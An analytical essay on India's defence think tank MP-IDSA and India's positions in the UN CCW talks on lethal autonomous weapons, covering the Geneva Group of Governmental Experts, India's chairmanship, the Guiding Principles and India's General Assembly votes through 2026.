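# The Manohar Parrikar Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses on lethal autonomous weapons and the UN talks in Geneva

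## The institute, the weapons and the Geneva talks

The Manohar Parrikar Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses (MP-IDSA) is a think tank in New Delhi that works on defence and security. Its researchers write about lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which, once activated, select and attack targets with little or no human intervention. Since 2014 governments have met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty, to discuss whether such weapons need new rules. The institute's researchers have concentrated on whether any rules should come from within the CCW or from a separate treaty, and on how much control people must keep over these weapons.

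### A think tank and its ministry

The institute dates from 11 November 1965, three years after India's border war with China. Sinha (2025), in *The Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses at 60*, traced it to the shock of that war, which in his account had exposed a lack of strategic thinking as well as military weakness. It was called the Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses (IDSA), the name on its older publications, until the government renamed it after Manohar Parrikar, a former defence minister. FORCE's *IDSA Renamed as Manohar Parrikar Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses* dates the change to 18 February 2020. The institute is legally a society, and its members approved the new name only in July and August 2021, according to the rules in MP-IDSA's *Memorandum of Association* (2024).

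The Ministry of Defence (MOD) funds the institute, but MP-IDSA describes itself as non-partisan and autonomous, with researchers from universities, the armed forces and the civil service who represent "a diversity of views". Its publications disclaim official standing. *India and the Global LAWS Debates*, an issue brief by the research analyst Meghna Pradhan, ends with a notice that the views are the author's and "do not necessarily reflect the views of the Manohar Parrikar IDSA" or those of the Indian government. Even the Director General, Sujan Chinoy, writes under such a notice. When he published "IDSA: Thinking Ahead For MOD", an article on the institute's history, in April 2026, MP-IDSA (2026) added that his views were personal and did not "in any way" reflect those of the institute.

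A disclaimer shows who is responsible for an article, but it is a poor guide to how far the article stands from government thinking, and the institute's rules give readers reason to ask. Members elect the president, who by convention is the defence minister. Since 2023, a president who is a cabinet minister has not needed re-election while in office. A cabinet committee sets the Director General's terms of service. The Foreign Secretary and the Defence Secretary, the top civil servants in their ministries, automatically sit on the governing Executive Council. The first council, in 1965, consisted of the defence minister, the army chief, five senior civil servants, two members of parliament and the Director General. By the time of the renaming, retired officers, a former ambassador and a professor held most of the elected seats.

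MP-IDSA's *Powers of EC* lists among the council's powers giving general direction to research and approving scholars' trips to meetings abroad, which also need political clearance from the foreign ministry. Personal links to the government are also close. Business Standard's *Nirmala Sitharaman elected IDSA President* reported that the then defence minister was elected unanimously on 23 November 2017, the month in which the UN's expert group on LAWS first met. Chinoy was a diplomat from 1981 to 2018 and spent four of those years at the National Security Council Secretariat, according to his biography, MP-IDSA's *Amb. Sujan R. Chinoy*. The institute openly aims to influence policy, and its *Vision Statement* lists "policy inputs for the country's security policies" among the things it exists to provide.

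An article that agrees with the government is therefore weak evidence of anything beyond its author's opinion, though none of this shows that officials dictate what analysts write. The author may have reached the same view independently, may share the officials' background and assumptions, or may be deferring to them, and readers can rarely tell which from the text alone. An article that departed from the official line would be better evidence of the institute's independence.

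### Weapons that select their own targets

States have never agreed on a definition of LAWS. Pradhan's MP-IDSA brief defines them as weapon systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets with limited or no intervention from a human operator. She adapted the wording from a US Department of Defense directive and widened it to include systems in which a person keeps a limited role.

A warship's close-in gun, the ship's last defence against missiles, illustrates the definition. Once the crew switches it to automatic mode, a radar searches for incoming objects, a computer checks each one's speed and course against stored criteria, and the gun turns and fires at any that meet them. Nobody approves individual bursts of fire. A sailor can watch and stop the gun, but has only seconds to do so. Navies have used such guns for decades.

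Much of the confusion about such weapons comes from the words "automatic", "automated" and "autonomous". Pradhan distinguished them at a staff meeting in December 2025, summarised in MP-IDSA's *Report of the Monday Morning Meeting* (2025). An automatic system responds to a trigger, as a landmine does to a footstep. An automated system follows predefined rules without discretion. An autonomous system has some discretion within the limits of its programming, so it replaces a person's judgement as well as their labour. Pradhan presented autonomy as a change in the nature of warfare, whereas earlier automation had only helped people carry out their own decisions.

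The close-in gun is hard to classify under this scheme. It selects and engages targets without anyone's approval, so it fits the definition in Pradhan's brief, but it does so by applying fixed rules about speed and course, which would make it merely automated. The boundary is even less clear because, according to the MP-IDSA meeting report, Pradhan also said that LAWS do not need artificial intelligence and that rule-based software can perform many autonomous functions. Governments have a practical interest in where the line falls, because a wide definition would bring weapons already in service under any new rules. India, for example, uses air defence systems and loitering munitions (flying weapons that circle over an area until they find a target). Pradhan judged that these do not yet meet the contested definitions of a fully autonomous weapon.

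Another set of terms describes the person's part in an attack. The "loop" is the cycle of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting. With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human *out of* the loop, nobody is involved after the weapon is activated.

These terms describe how a weapon is used better than they describe the weapon itself. A sailor who orders the close-in gun to fire is in the loop, and one who supervises its automatic mode is on the loop. If the missile comes in too fast for anyone to react, the supervisor is on the loop in name only. Participants at the December 2025 meeting made much the same point about missile defence and drone interception, where they thought people had in effect handed the decision to the machine beforehand. One of the main disputes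 in Geneva is whether such supervision amounts to "meaningful human control", a phrase that many states use but none has defined to general satisfaction.

### A convention that works by consensus

The CCW belongs to international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. IHL requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. The CCW adds rules for particular weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately.

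The convention has two layers, as the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs explains in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*. A framework convention contains general provisions, such as how states join and how they add new rules. Five protocols contain the prohibitions, and they deal with fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. States accept each protocol separately. Of the 126 parties in July 2023, 119 had joined the protocol on fragments and 97 had joined the one on explosive remnants.

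Any party may propose a further protocol, so a rule on LAWS could join the existing five without an entirely new treaty. The parties set a precedent for acting early in 1995, when they adopted the protocol on blinding lasers before anyone had used such a weapon in war.

Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, put the number of countries in the talks at 128. The CCW is attractive as a place to make rules on autonomous weapons largely because its parties include the states best able to build them, such as the United States, Russia, China and India.

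They can also stop the proceedings. Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, an article by the former UN disarmament chief Angela Kane, contrasts the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote, with the CCW, which decides by consensus. A decision in the CCW passes only if no party objects, and Kane thought this clearly mattered to states when they chose where to hold the talks. The rule covers mandates as well as final texts, so a state that dislikes the idea of a treaty can block negotiations before they begin. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia did this at the Review Conference of November 2026, when it would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report.

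### From informal meetings to a drafting mandate

The talks began with a report by Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. After it appeared, the CCW's parties decided in 2013 to hold an informal meeting of experts, according to UNODA's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW*. The meeting took place in Geneva on 13–16 May 2014, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2014) called it the first multilateral meeting on the subject. A French ambassador chaired it, and a German ambassador chaired two more, in 2015 and 2016.

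In December 2016 the CCW's Fifth Review Conference formalised the talks by creating a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). All the CCW's parties are members, and other states, international organisations, campaigners and academics may attend. Article 36's *States to start formal talks on killer robots in 2017* (2016) saw promise in the step, because earlier expert groups under the CCW had led to binding protocols. The group's first mandate, however, was only to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options", which did not commit anyone to drafting anything.

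The GGE first met in November 2017. Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India chaired it in 2017 and 2018. The group agreed on ten non-binding Guiding Principles in 2018 and added an eleventh in 2019. Progress then slowed. The group produced no report in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2021 it met for 20 days without adopting a substantive one. In December 2021, the Sixth Review Conference told the group to consider proposals and "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". By 2023 the group had converged on the view that states must not use weapons in this field that cannot comply with IHL, a modest result because the same is true of any weapon.

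Later in 2023 the parties gave the group a mandate closer to drafting. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) quotes the mandate as asking for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". "Elements" are passages that could go into a finished text. The wording left open whether that text would be a protocol, which binds the states that join it, or a political declaration, which has no legal force. From 2024 the Netherlands chaired the group and led work on a "rolling text", a draft that it revised and presented again from one session to the next. The mandate ran out in 2026.

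### Prohibition, regulation or existing law

Pradhan's MP-IDSA brief sorts states into three camps. The first wants to prohibit LAWS altogether, arguing that they reduce people to targets, blur responsibility for killing and cannot comply with IHL. The second wants regulation that keeps meaningful human control over the use of force. Several of its members would ban systems that cannot comply with IHL and set conditions on the rest. The third, in which Russia has been the most vocal, holds that existing law is enough if states apply it properly.

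The scheme is a useful orientation, but its membership lists should be treated with caution because they are based on a Human Rights Watch report of August 2020. The brief names 30 states in the prohibition camp, among them Austria, Brazil, China and Pakistan. Automated Decision Research had counted 130 states in favour of a legally binding instrument by September 2026. The two figures measure different things, since a state can support a binding instrument that regulates without banning everything and still belong in the second camp. India is hard to place. Pradhan lists it with the regulators, alongside the United States, but observes that both countries lean towards the view that existing law is enough.

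### What the documents can establish

Official UN records are the best evidence of what states agreed, when, and under whose chairmanship. They are less informative about what states wanted, because every party has to accept a GGE report. The report therefore goes only as far as all of them would accept, and it may leave out proposals that some states made. The best evidence of the Indian government's position is India's own statements and working papers.

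Signed analyses from the institute show what a particular author argued. They often mix descriptions of Indian policy with recommendations, and the two need to be separated. Pradhan is giving advice when she writes that India "must resist fragmentation" of the Geneva process, but she is reporting a position when she writes that India supports a voluntary political declaration. Her citation for that position is a commentary by two writers at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, not an Indian statement. Details also need checking, since at one point the brief attributes the ban on blinding lasers to a "Protocol VI", which does not exist; the ban is in Protocol IV.

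Reports of meetings show which subjects the institute took up and who was invited to speak. They are weaker evidence of a speaker's exact words or considered position, because someone else usually writes them. Khyati Singh, another research analyst, prepared the MP-IDSA report of December 2025, whose published title has "Legal" where "Lethal" was evidently meant. The report does not name the people who asked questions or commented from the floor, so a reader cannot attribute the remark about missile defence to any one scholar, let alone to the institute or the government.

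## The official record of India's chairmanship, 2017–2018

In December 2016, the CCW's parties named Amandeep Singh Gill chair of the GGE. He was India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's arms-control negotiating forum in Geneva, and had recently run the foreign ministry's disarmament division in New Delhi. The group met three times under him, for five days each time, in November 2017, April 2018 and August 2018.

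The chair plans the programme, invites speakers, circulates papers and drafts the report. The group adopts its report by consensus, so the chair cannot impose a text over a party's objection. The parties restated this rule in the UN's *Final report* (2017) on their annual meeting. Gill did not speak for India while he presided. India had its own delegation, which Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists among the national speakers on the first day.

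The two roles could still conflict. In a commentary for The Wire at the time of the appointment, Arun Mohan Sukumar of the Observer Research Foundation, another Delhi think tank, wrote that India would have to balance other members' contradictory positions while advancing its own interests. He advised India not to steer the outcome towards any camp.

### November 2017

The parties had planned ten days of talks for 2017, but the group got only five because some parties had not paid their dues. Teicher (2025), in *Nations debate autonomous weapons systems*, counted 86 countries at the session. Gill circulated a "food-for-thought paper" beforehand and arranged four expert panels, on technology, military effects, law and ethics, and issues that cut across all three. In an AFP story published by The Guardian, *'Robots are not taking over,' says head of UN body* (2017), he warned against "emotionalising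 or dramatising this issue".

Delegations disagreed about the scope of the talks and what they should lead to. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 5, No. 3*, Brazil, Ireland and Switzerland objected to confining the talks to future technologies, and Brazil and Ireland also resisted limiting them to "lethal" systems. Acheson (2017), in *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?*, reported that most states thought a legally binding instrument was the best option. Acheson was writing for Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks closely and sympathises with that majority.

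Gill tabled a first draft of the report on the Thursday and a second on the Friday, when the group adopted the final version. The report affirmed that IHL applies fully to LAWS and that states remain responsible for deploying any new weapon in armed conflict. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS finalises report*, it added that the group's work should not hamper civilian research. The group also agreed that the CCW was an appropriate place to deal with the issue. A separate chair's summary covered views on which the group could not agree, including the idea of a pre-emptive ban.

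That result offered little to anyone who wanted a treaty. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI judged that the group had made no substantive decisions. Writing on the session's closing day in *In pursuit of the unizonk*, Acheson (2017) expected the existing mandate to carry over into 2018 and called this "a bit frustrating" for the majority. A week later the parties' annual meeting welcomed the group's conclusions, gave it ten days in 2018 and kept Gill as chair.

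### April and August 2018

The agenda for 2018 had four items: how to characterise the weapons, the human element in using force, possible military applications, and policy options. The UN's *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) covers both meetings.

Gill left the definition open. He later described a "LEGO exercise" in April, in which delegations collected attributes that a definition might eventually need, without choosing among them. They could sort these attributes in four ways: by setting aside whatever was irrelevant to the CCW, by building a master list and testing each entry, by starting from the decisions handed over to machines, or by starting from the consequences they wanted or feared. The method kept the talks moving but did not resolve the old dispute about scope between delegations that held existing weapons were outside the discussion and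 those that held the weapons in question already existed.

One of the four real systems that delegations presented was an anti-tank artillery shell that releases two munitions. Each munition scans an area 200 metres across with heat and radar sensors. If it detects a target, it fires a metal slug, and otherwise it destroys itself. People choose the target area but cannot intervene after release. The system had been in service for fifteen years and had passed legal reviews in two states. Its presenter argued that its precision made it less destructive than an ordinary explosive warhead. A definition based on whether a person can stop the attack would cover this shell, but one limited to machines that learn or set their own goals might not.

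Gill put the competing terms for human control into a grid of four verbs (such as "maintaining" and "ensuring"), six qualifiers (such as "meaningful" and "appropriate") and eight nouns (such as "control" and "judgment"), enough for 192 different phrases. He then offered delegations a diagram, which became known as the "sunrise slide", that divided a weapon's life into stages so that they could consider what people do at each one. The slide began with four stages. By August, after delegations had suggested additions, the stages ran from political direction before development, through research, testing, deployment and use, to assessment afterwards. Some delegations welcomed the change of approach because they doubted that any single notion, such as a human in the loop, could describe a person's whole role.

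At the August meeting, the group had to decide what to do next. Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument "to ensure meaningful human control over critical functions". Germany proposed the smaller step of exploring and agreeing options for an "outcome document". Others wanted to keep the existing mandate, and one suggestion was to cut the 2019 meeting to five days. The policy options were a binding instrument, a political declaration, practical measures to improve compliance with existing law, and no further legal measures.

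The report described all of these without choosing among them. It recommended ten more days of meetings in 2019, but the group eventually got seven. The group made little progress during Gill's two years as chair on the central question of whether to negotiate.

### Ten principles, and then an eleventh

The main product of August 2018 was a list headed "Possible Guiding Principles". The group affirmed them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so they bound nobody. In substance they are:

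- (a) IHL applies fully to all weapons, including any LAWS that states may develop or use.
- (b) Humans keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines.
- (c) States must ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using new weapons, including by operating them within a responsible human chain of command.
- (d) States must determine, in line with their legal obligations, whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon.
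- (e) States developing or acquiring such weapons should consider physical security, protection against hacking, and the risks of proliferation and of terrorists obtaining them.
- (f) Risk assessment should be part of design, development, testing and deployment.
- (g) States should consider how these technologies could help them comply with IHL.
- (h) Policy measures should not treat the technology as if it were human.
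- (i) Measures taken in the CCW should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology.
- (j) The CCW offers an appropriate framework, which seeks a balance between military necessity and humanitarian considerations.

Later accounts often attribute more to this list than it contains. India has argued that the talks should not stigmatise technology, but no principle uses the word "stigmatise". Principles (g), (h) and (i) come closest to that position. Principle (j) describes the CCW as "an appropriate framework", but not the only one. Meghna Pradhan writes in a footnote to her 2025 brief for MP-IDSA that the principles call for transparency and predictability and include a rule that LAWS should not undermine existing arms control, but the text contains neither the call nor the rule.

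The number of principles also causes confusion, because only the ten above date from Gill's chairmanship. The group added the eleventh in 2019, under another chair, and UNODA records that the CCW's parties endorsed the full set that November. Under the eleventh principle, human-machine interaction should ensure that any use of these weapons complies with international law, and the amount of interaction needed depends on the weapon and the circumstances of its use.

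A commentary on India's position from the Carnegie Endowment nevertheless credits India, "as the chair of the GGE in 2017", with leading the group towards all eleven, although it dates their release to 2019. The error is small, but it credits India's chairmanship with the one principle that deals directly with how people and machines should work together. Gill's work on the sunrise slide laid the groundwork for that principle, but the chairmanship can't be given more credit than that because of the dates.

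### Gill's later view of such forums

Three years after the last session, Gill (2021) asked in *The changing role of multilateral forums in regulating armed conflict in the digital age* whether bodies like the GGE can regulate digital weapons at all. By then he was running a research collaborative in Geneva, and he was partly assessing talks he had chaired himself.

Much of Gill's answer is discouraging. These forums meet for only a week or two a year, while the technology changes within months. The participants are diplomats, although private companies develop most of the technology. Gill recalled that he had not seen a single exchange with industry in arms-control meetings at two other UN bodies between 2010 and 2017. The technology is also hard to control. Inspectors can watch for the separation of plutonium from spent fuel, but software has no comparable step to monitor, and the same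 code may serve a civilian or a military purpose.

He thought the CCW better placed than most, partly because of its membership, its ability to add protocols and its focus on armed conflict. When the Chinese delegate raised concerns in 2017 about the reference to IHL, the reply was that the talks were about lethal force in war, where IHL plainly applies. A separate UN group on cyber security broke down the same year, chiefly over whether international law applied to cyber conflict. However, states that saw the matter as one of human rights were uneasy about the focus on IHL. Sierra Leone wanted the UN's Human Rights Council to keep considering it in parallel.

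Gill concluded that diplomats should put less emphasis on treaties and use a mixture of legal, political and technical norms. For LAWS, he proposed keeping the eleven principles as a core and adding three things. First, states would reach practical understandings on reviewing weapons and ruling out those that cannot comply with IHL. Second, they would reach similar understandings on the quality of human control over military AI, including software that only advises commanders. Third, the CCW would regularly discuss technology, with a formal place for industry. Each government would carry out the understandings itself, and regularly comparing experience in Geneva would create peer pressure.

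He accepted the criticism that principles might not be enough, but answered that they let states build agreement while still differing about the final form. Peer pressure would have little effect on a state that kept its weapons reviews secret. Delegations had already noted in 2018 that governments publish few of these reviews, which makes their quality hard to judge.

### Did the chairmanship shape the rules in India's favour?

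In the same MP-IDSA brief, Pradhan writes that by chairing the group India ensured that it remained "a participant in shaping norms which do not compromise its own security imperatives". This could mean only that India took part in the talks, which it would have done as a party anyway. More interestingly, it could mean that the chairmanship helped to produce norms that suited India.

The norms certainly suited India. Pradhan describes India as insisting that IHL applies and that humans are responsible for what weapons do, which corresponds to principles (a) and (b). India's interest in protecting civilian technology corresponds to (i), and its belief that autonomy could make attacks more precise fits (g). The closest match is with (j). In a working paper for a later session, the Government of India's *Emerging Technologies in the area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, India committed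 itself to addressing LAWS within the CCW, which "seeks to balance military necessity with humanitarian considerations". This is nearly the wording of the principle, but because the paper came later, India may have been quoting the group.

Other states had their own reasons to accept the same points. The group had already agreed in November 2017 that IHL applied and that the CCW was a suitable forum, which the large military powers also preferred. The consensus rule also protected India whoever presided, because its delegation could have blocked any principle that threatened its security.

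The sunrise slide is better evidence for Pradhan's claim, because the chair devised it himself. Gill wrote that it let the group move beyond the conceptual debate about "meaningful human control", the phrase on which Austria, Brazil and Chile wanted to build a treaty. A line on the slide indicated that national rules could cover every stage of a weapon's life, while international regulation might cover only some. That would suit a government wary of binding rules. Gill denied that the slide excluded international law from research and testing, and said that the extent of international regulation was still open. His later preference for mixed norms over treaties also resembles India's support for a political declaration. This evidence suggests that the chair influenced the discussion and that he and his government held similar views, but it does not show that he was acting on its behalf.

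To show that, one would need an Indian proposal that predated the chair's text, differed from what others were asking for, and stayed in the final version despite opposition. Instructions from New Delhi or the recollections of other delegates would also help. The public record offers little of this kind. India submitted no working paper of its own in 2018, according to the UN report's annexes, and Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists none for 2017. Sukumar had observed at the outset that officials in New Delhi were hardly discussing AI in warfare, so the government may not have had a detailed position for Gill to advance. Reaching Critical Will does list both drafts of the 2017 report, and comparing them with India's statements would be a sensible place to start.

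### IDSA during the chairmanship

There is little evidence of IDSA's own work on the GGE in these two years, though it may still have published some. The clearest example is a chapter on the military perspective by Ajey Lele of IDSA in UNODA's *Perspectives on lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2017), which was prepared with the first session in mind and has an introduction by Gill. Lele returned to the subject in a 2019 article. The chapter shows that IDSA contributed to the discussion around the talks, but it is not evidence that Lele and Gill coordinated their views.

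IDSA also sent representatives to a conference on the CCW in Delhi on 5–6 December 2017, which included a session on autonomous weapons. The Indian Society of International Law and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) organised it with the foreign ministry's support, according to their conference report. V. K. Singh, a junior foreign minister, said India had gone from supporting the CCW to contributing to it and now sponsoring it. The ICRC's vice president congratulated India on its "successful chairing" of the GGE. The report does not attribute anything from the working sessions to individual participants, so there is no record of what, if anything, the institute's representatives said there about autonomous weapons.

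## The institute's published case for the CCW over a new treaty

MP-IDSA published a detailed case for the CCW on 22 May 2025, almost seven years after Gill's last session as chair. The GGE's mandate then had about a year and a half left. In the issue brief, "India and the Global LAWS Debates", Meghna Pradhan argues that India should seek a political declaration inside the CCW, based on the eleven Guiding Principles, and resist any treaty negotiated elsewhere.

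### Effects, timing and existing controls

As Pradhan presents it, India's legal position is that IHL applies to what a weapon does, not to the technology inside it. Her example is blinding lasers, which the CCW bans because of what they do to eyesight, although armies may still use lasers for other purposes. On this reasoning, autonomy is not objectionable in itself, and it may help armed forces comply with the law if it makes their attacks more precise.

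The distinction is less clear than Pradhan suggests. The laser protocol covers weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, so design matters as well as effect. The CCW's rules on mines go further into how a weapon is built by requiring anti-personnel mines to be detectable. In an explanation of its votes at the UN, India (2025) said that it had stopped producing undetectable mines and had made all its anti-personnel mines detectable. Supporters of a treaty can also accept her premise, because many of them object to taking people out of the decision to kill, which concerns how a weapon is used rather than what it is made of.

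She also thinks binding limits would come too early. States have not agreed on what autonomy means, AI is changing quickly, and much of the technology has civilian uses, so a treaty could stigmatise it and hold back useful research. This worry is reasonable for a treaty that banned technologies, but weaker for one that banned particular uses in war, because civilian developers would have little to give up.

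In the meantime, Pradhan points out, governments already control trade in many of the parts. Her MP-IDSA brief lists two international arrangements in detail:

- The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which exporting states coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use goods. Its lists include fire-control equipment, drones, sensors, navigation systems and autonomous submersibles.
- The Missile Technology Control Regime, whose strictest category includes drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres.

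Pradhan adds nuclear suppliers' controls on industrial robots, and rules in the EU, the United States, China and India, including India's SCOMET list. Such controls can slow the spread of components, but they do not limit what a government does with a weapon it has built itself. She also wrongly lists Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as a control on deploying LAWS near nuclear facilities. That article deals only with transferring nuclear weapons and helping other states to acquire them.

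### China, Pakistan and India's treaty record

Much of the case rests on India's neighbours. Pakistan has nuclear weapons, and China is modernising its forces around what it calls "intelligentised" warfare, which relies heavily on autonomy. Pradhan concludes that India must keep its technological options open and cannot let a legal framework lock in the advantage of more advanced states, including China.

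She does not explain how a treaty would do that. A ban that applied equally to everyone would, on its face, restrict the leading states most. Her fear could come true in at least two ways. China might join a treaty and cheat, and inspectors would struggle to catch it because, as Gill observed, software is hard to monitor. Or the advanced states might write definitions that exempted what they had already built. India has itself proposed something close to this. In the working paper it submitted six days before Pradhan's brief appeared, it asked that any framework exclude weapons already in use with a human in or on the loop. That exclusion would protect China's existing systems as well as India's.

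Pradhan supports her case with the treaties India has refused. India stayed out of the NPT, which allows five states to keep nuclear weapons and requires the other members to forgo them, and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT), which prohibits nuclear tests. She calls both "discriminatory bargains". India also stayed out of the Ottawa Convention, the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, because of its border with Pakistan. But it joined the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. She suggests this may be because their bans are universal and verified.

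Equality explains both of those cases better than verification does, because each convention bans the same thing for every member, and the biological weapons convention has no inspection system. A treaty on LAWS could also bind every member equally, so the nuclear precedents are a reason to reject an unequal treaty but not every binding one.

The Ottawa treaty is the closer precedent. It applies the same ban to every member, but India refused to join because it wanted mines for its own defence. India instead accepted the CCW's amended protocol on mines, which it praised in the same UN statement for taking account of states' legitimate defence needs, "especially those with long borders". Pradhan in effect recommends that India make the same choice on autonomous weapons, choosing looser rules that it helps to write over a stricter treaty that it would probably not join.

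### A treaty without the main military powers

Pradhan expects a treaty made outside the CCW to have limited effect, because the main users of a weapon have stayed out of most similar agreements. India would then have to choose between being left out of the rule-making and giving up the technology.

She is probably right that several of the main powers would stay out, but that does not mean the treaty would achieve little. The United States, Russia, China and India all belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, one of her own examples. States that stay outside a treaty may also adjust to it. India has not joined the Ottawa Convention on anti-personnel mines, but it supports their eventual elimination, has a moratorium on exporting them and attends the convention's meetings as an observer. It has also not joined the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty, but told the UN that its export controls meet that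 treaty's objectives.

None of this proves that the treaties changed Indian policy. India may have adopted the same measures for its own reasons, and it credits the CCW for the changes to its mines. But India evidently thinks it is worth explaining how its conduct compares with rules it has not accepted, and a treaty on LAWS might put similar pressure on states that do not join it.

The objection about limited effect also applies to Pradhan's alternative. A political declaration binds nobody, and she does not explain why one would restrain China or Pakistan. Her brief also describes a US-led declaration of 2023 on military AI, which had 58 signatories when she wrote, India not among them. She recommends a separate declaration, backed by the UN. Her best answer to the objection is that a declaration would be a first step. It would set basic safeguards now and allow more detailed regulation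 under the CCW once states agree on what they are regulating. She also proposes confidence-building measures and common standards for testing whether autonomous systems comply with IHL.

### Which states want a ban

Pradhan counts China among the states that want to prohibit the development, production and use of LAWS, but this overstates China's position. In April 2018, at a session Gill chaired, China called for a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing or producing them. It also defined such weapons narrowly, as machines that nobody could stop once they had started, so the ban would have covered few systems that an army might want.

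The correction strengthens Pradhan's argument. If China wanted to give up these weapons, India would have less reason to fear a treaty. A ban on use alone would leave China free to build and stockpile them, and India would have to trust China not to use them in a crisis.

India's working paper may explain why Pradhan lists India among the states that favour regulation yet sees it leaning towards existing law. In it, the Government of India supports prohibiting the use of fully autonomous LAWS "which cannot be used in compliance with IHL" and asks the GGE to identify appropriate regulations for the rest. Pradhan attributes this two-tier approach to "several states" without naming India.

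In substance, though, the proposal adds little to existing law, which already forbids using a weapon in ways that break IHL. India would limit the framework to lethal systems designed for use against people, leave out uncrewed vehicles, and have each government implement the regulations according to its own policies, so a state could accept the proposal and change very little.

The working paper also differs from the brief on what kind of document should result. It neither calls for a political declaration nor describes binding rules as premature. It refers throughout to a "framework", which could cover a declaration or binding rules. In Geneva the previous November, India (2024) had been just as non-committal, telling the CCW's parties that it "would not like to prejudge the outcome". These official documents firmly support Pradhan's account of India's preference for the CCW, but they do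 not confirm her statement that India supports a voluntary declaration.

India's reasons for preferring the CCW also differ somewhat from Pradhan's. In its 2024 statement, India stressed the balance between humanitarian concerns and military necessity, and argued that dealing with LAWS would strengthen the convention. Pradhan is more open about national interest, and thinks India should stay in a forum where it cannot be left out of major decisions.

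### India's votes at the General Assembly

Pradhan does not discuss India's votes on LAWS at the UN in New York, although India had voted twice before she wrote. She quotes India as emphasising respect for the laws of war "in a recent UN resolution", but her footnote cites an Indian statement, not a resolution.

The votes matter because the General Assembly decides by majority and India has no veto there. Draft resolutions on disarmament go to the Assembly's First Committee before the full Assembly. Resolutions do not bind states, but they can start a process that leads to a treaty. The Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote in 2013, after a conference that required consensus had failed to agree on it.

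The first resolution on LAWS, in 2023, mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect views and write a report, and it acknowledged the GGE's work. India still voted against it in the committee, one of only five states to do so, according to CADE Project's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. Belarus and Mali also opposed it, and Russia announced that it would vote against it, according to the United Nations record of the meeting. Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* lists eight abstentions.

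In 2024 India abstained on a new resolution. According to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, the resolution provided for talks in New York open to all states, including those outside the CCW. India (2024) said in its explanation of vote that such parallel processes duplicated the GGE's work. It also voted against two paragraphs of the preamble. One brought in human rights law and international criminal law, which India thought were outside the committee's subject. The other referred to what India called "contentious concepts on which there is no agreement".

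In November 2025, six months after Pradhan's brief, India voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. The resolution called on the CCW to finish its elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. India thanked the sponsors for accommodating its concerns and repeated that the CCW was the right forum, but it abstained on a reference to human rights law.

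| Year | First Committee (for–against–abstaining) | Full Assembly | India's vote in the committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152 in favour | Against |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166 in favour | Abstained |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | In favour |

*166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* gives the full Assembly's figures for the first two years, and the UN's voting record gives those for 2025. In 2026 the committee passed another resolution with 163 votes, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. That total does not show how India voted.

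India moved from opposing the resolutions to supporting them, but its stated view of the CCW as a forum hardly changed. It became more willing to vote yes as the resolutions turned back towards the CCW, which supports Pradhan's claim that the forum is central to Indian policy. The evidence is weaker for her claim that India thinks binding rules are premature, because in 2025 India endorsed a resolution that anticipated negotiations. That endorsement is compatible with her claim only because nobody had decided whether the instrument would be binding.

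Pradhan's omission of the votes also makes India's position look more comfortable than it was. She presents India as a potential "leading voice", but in 2023 it was in a very small minority on a resolution that did little more than ask for a report.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

Pradhan expected the GGE's mandate to end in 2026 without much consensus. The subject might then go to a vote in the General Assembly, where she thought a legal prohibition could win because the "ban coalition" had more voters. Her lists do not support that reasoning, since 30 states are far from a majority of the UN's 193 members. Automated Decision Research's broader count of 130 states in favour of a binding instrument makes her prediction more plausible.

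The GGE did better than she expected. In September 2026 the Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had reached consensus in the group, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). By then, Automated Decision Research had counted 76 states ready to negotiate based on the group's text. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its membership. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross committee had also called the group's work "an ideal basis" for negotiations.

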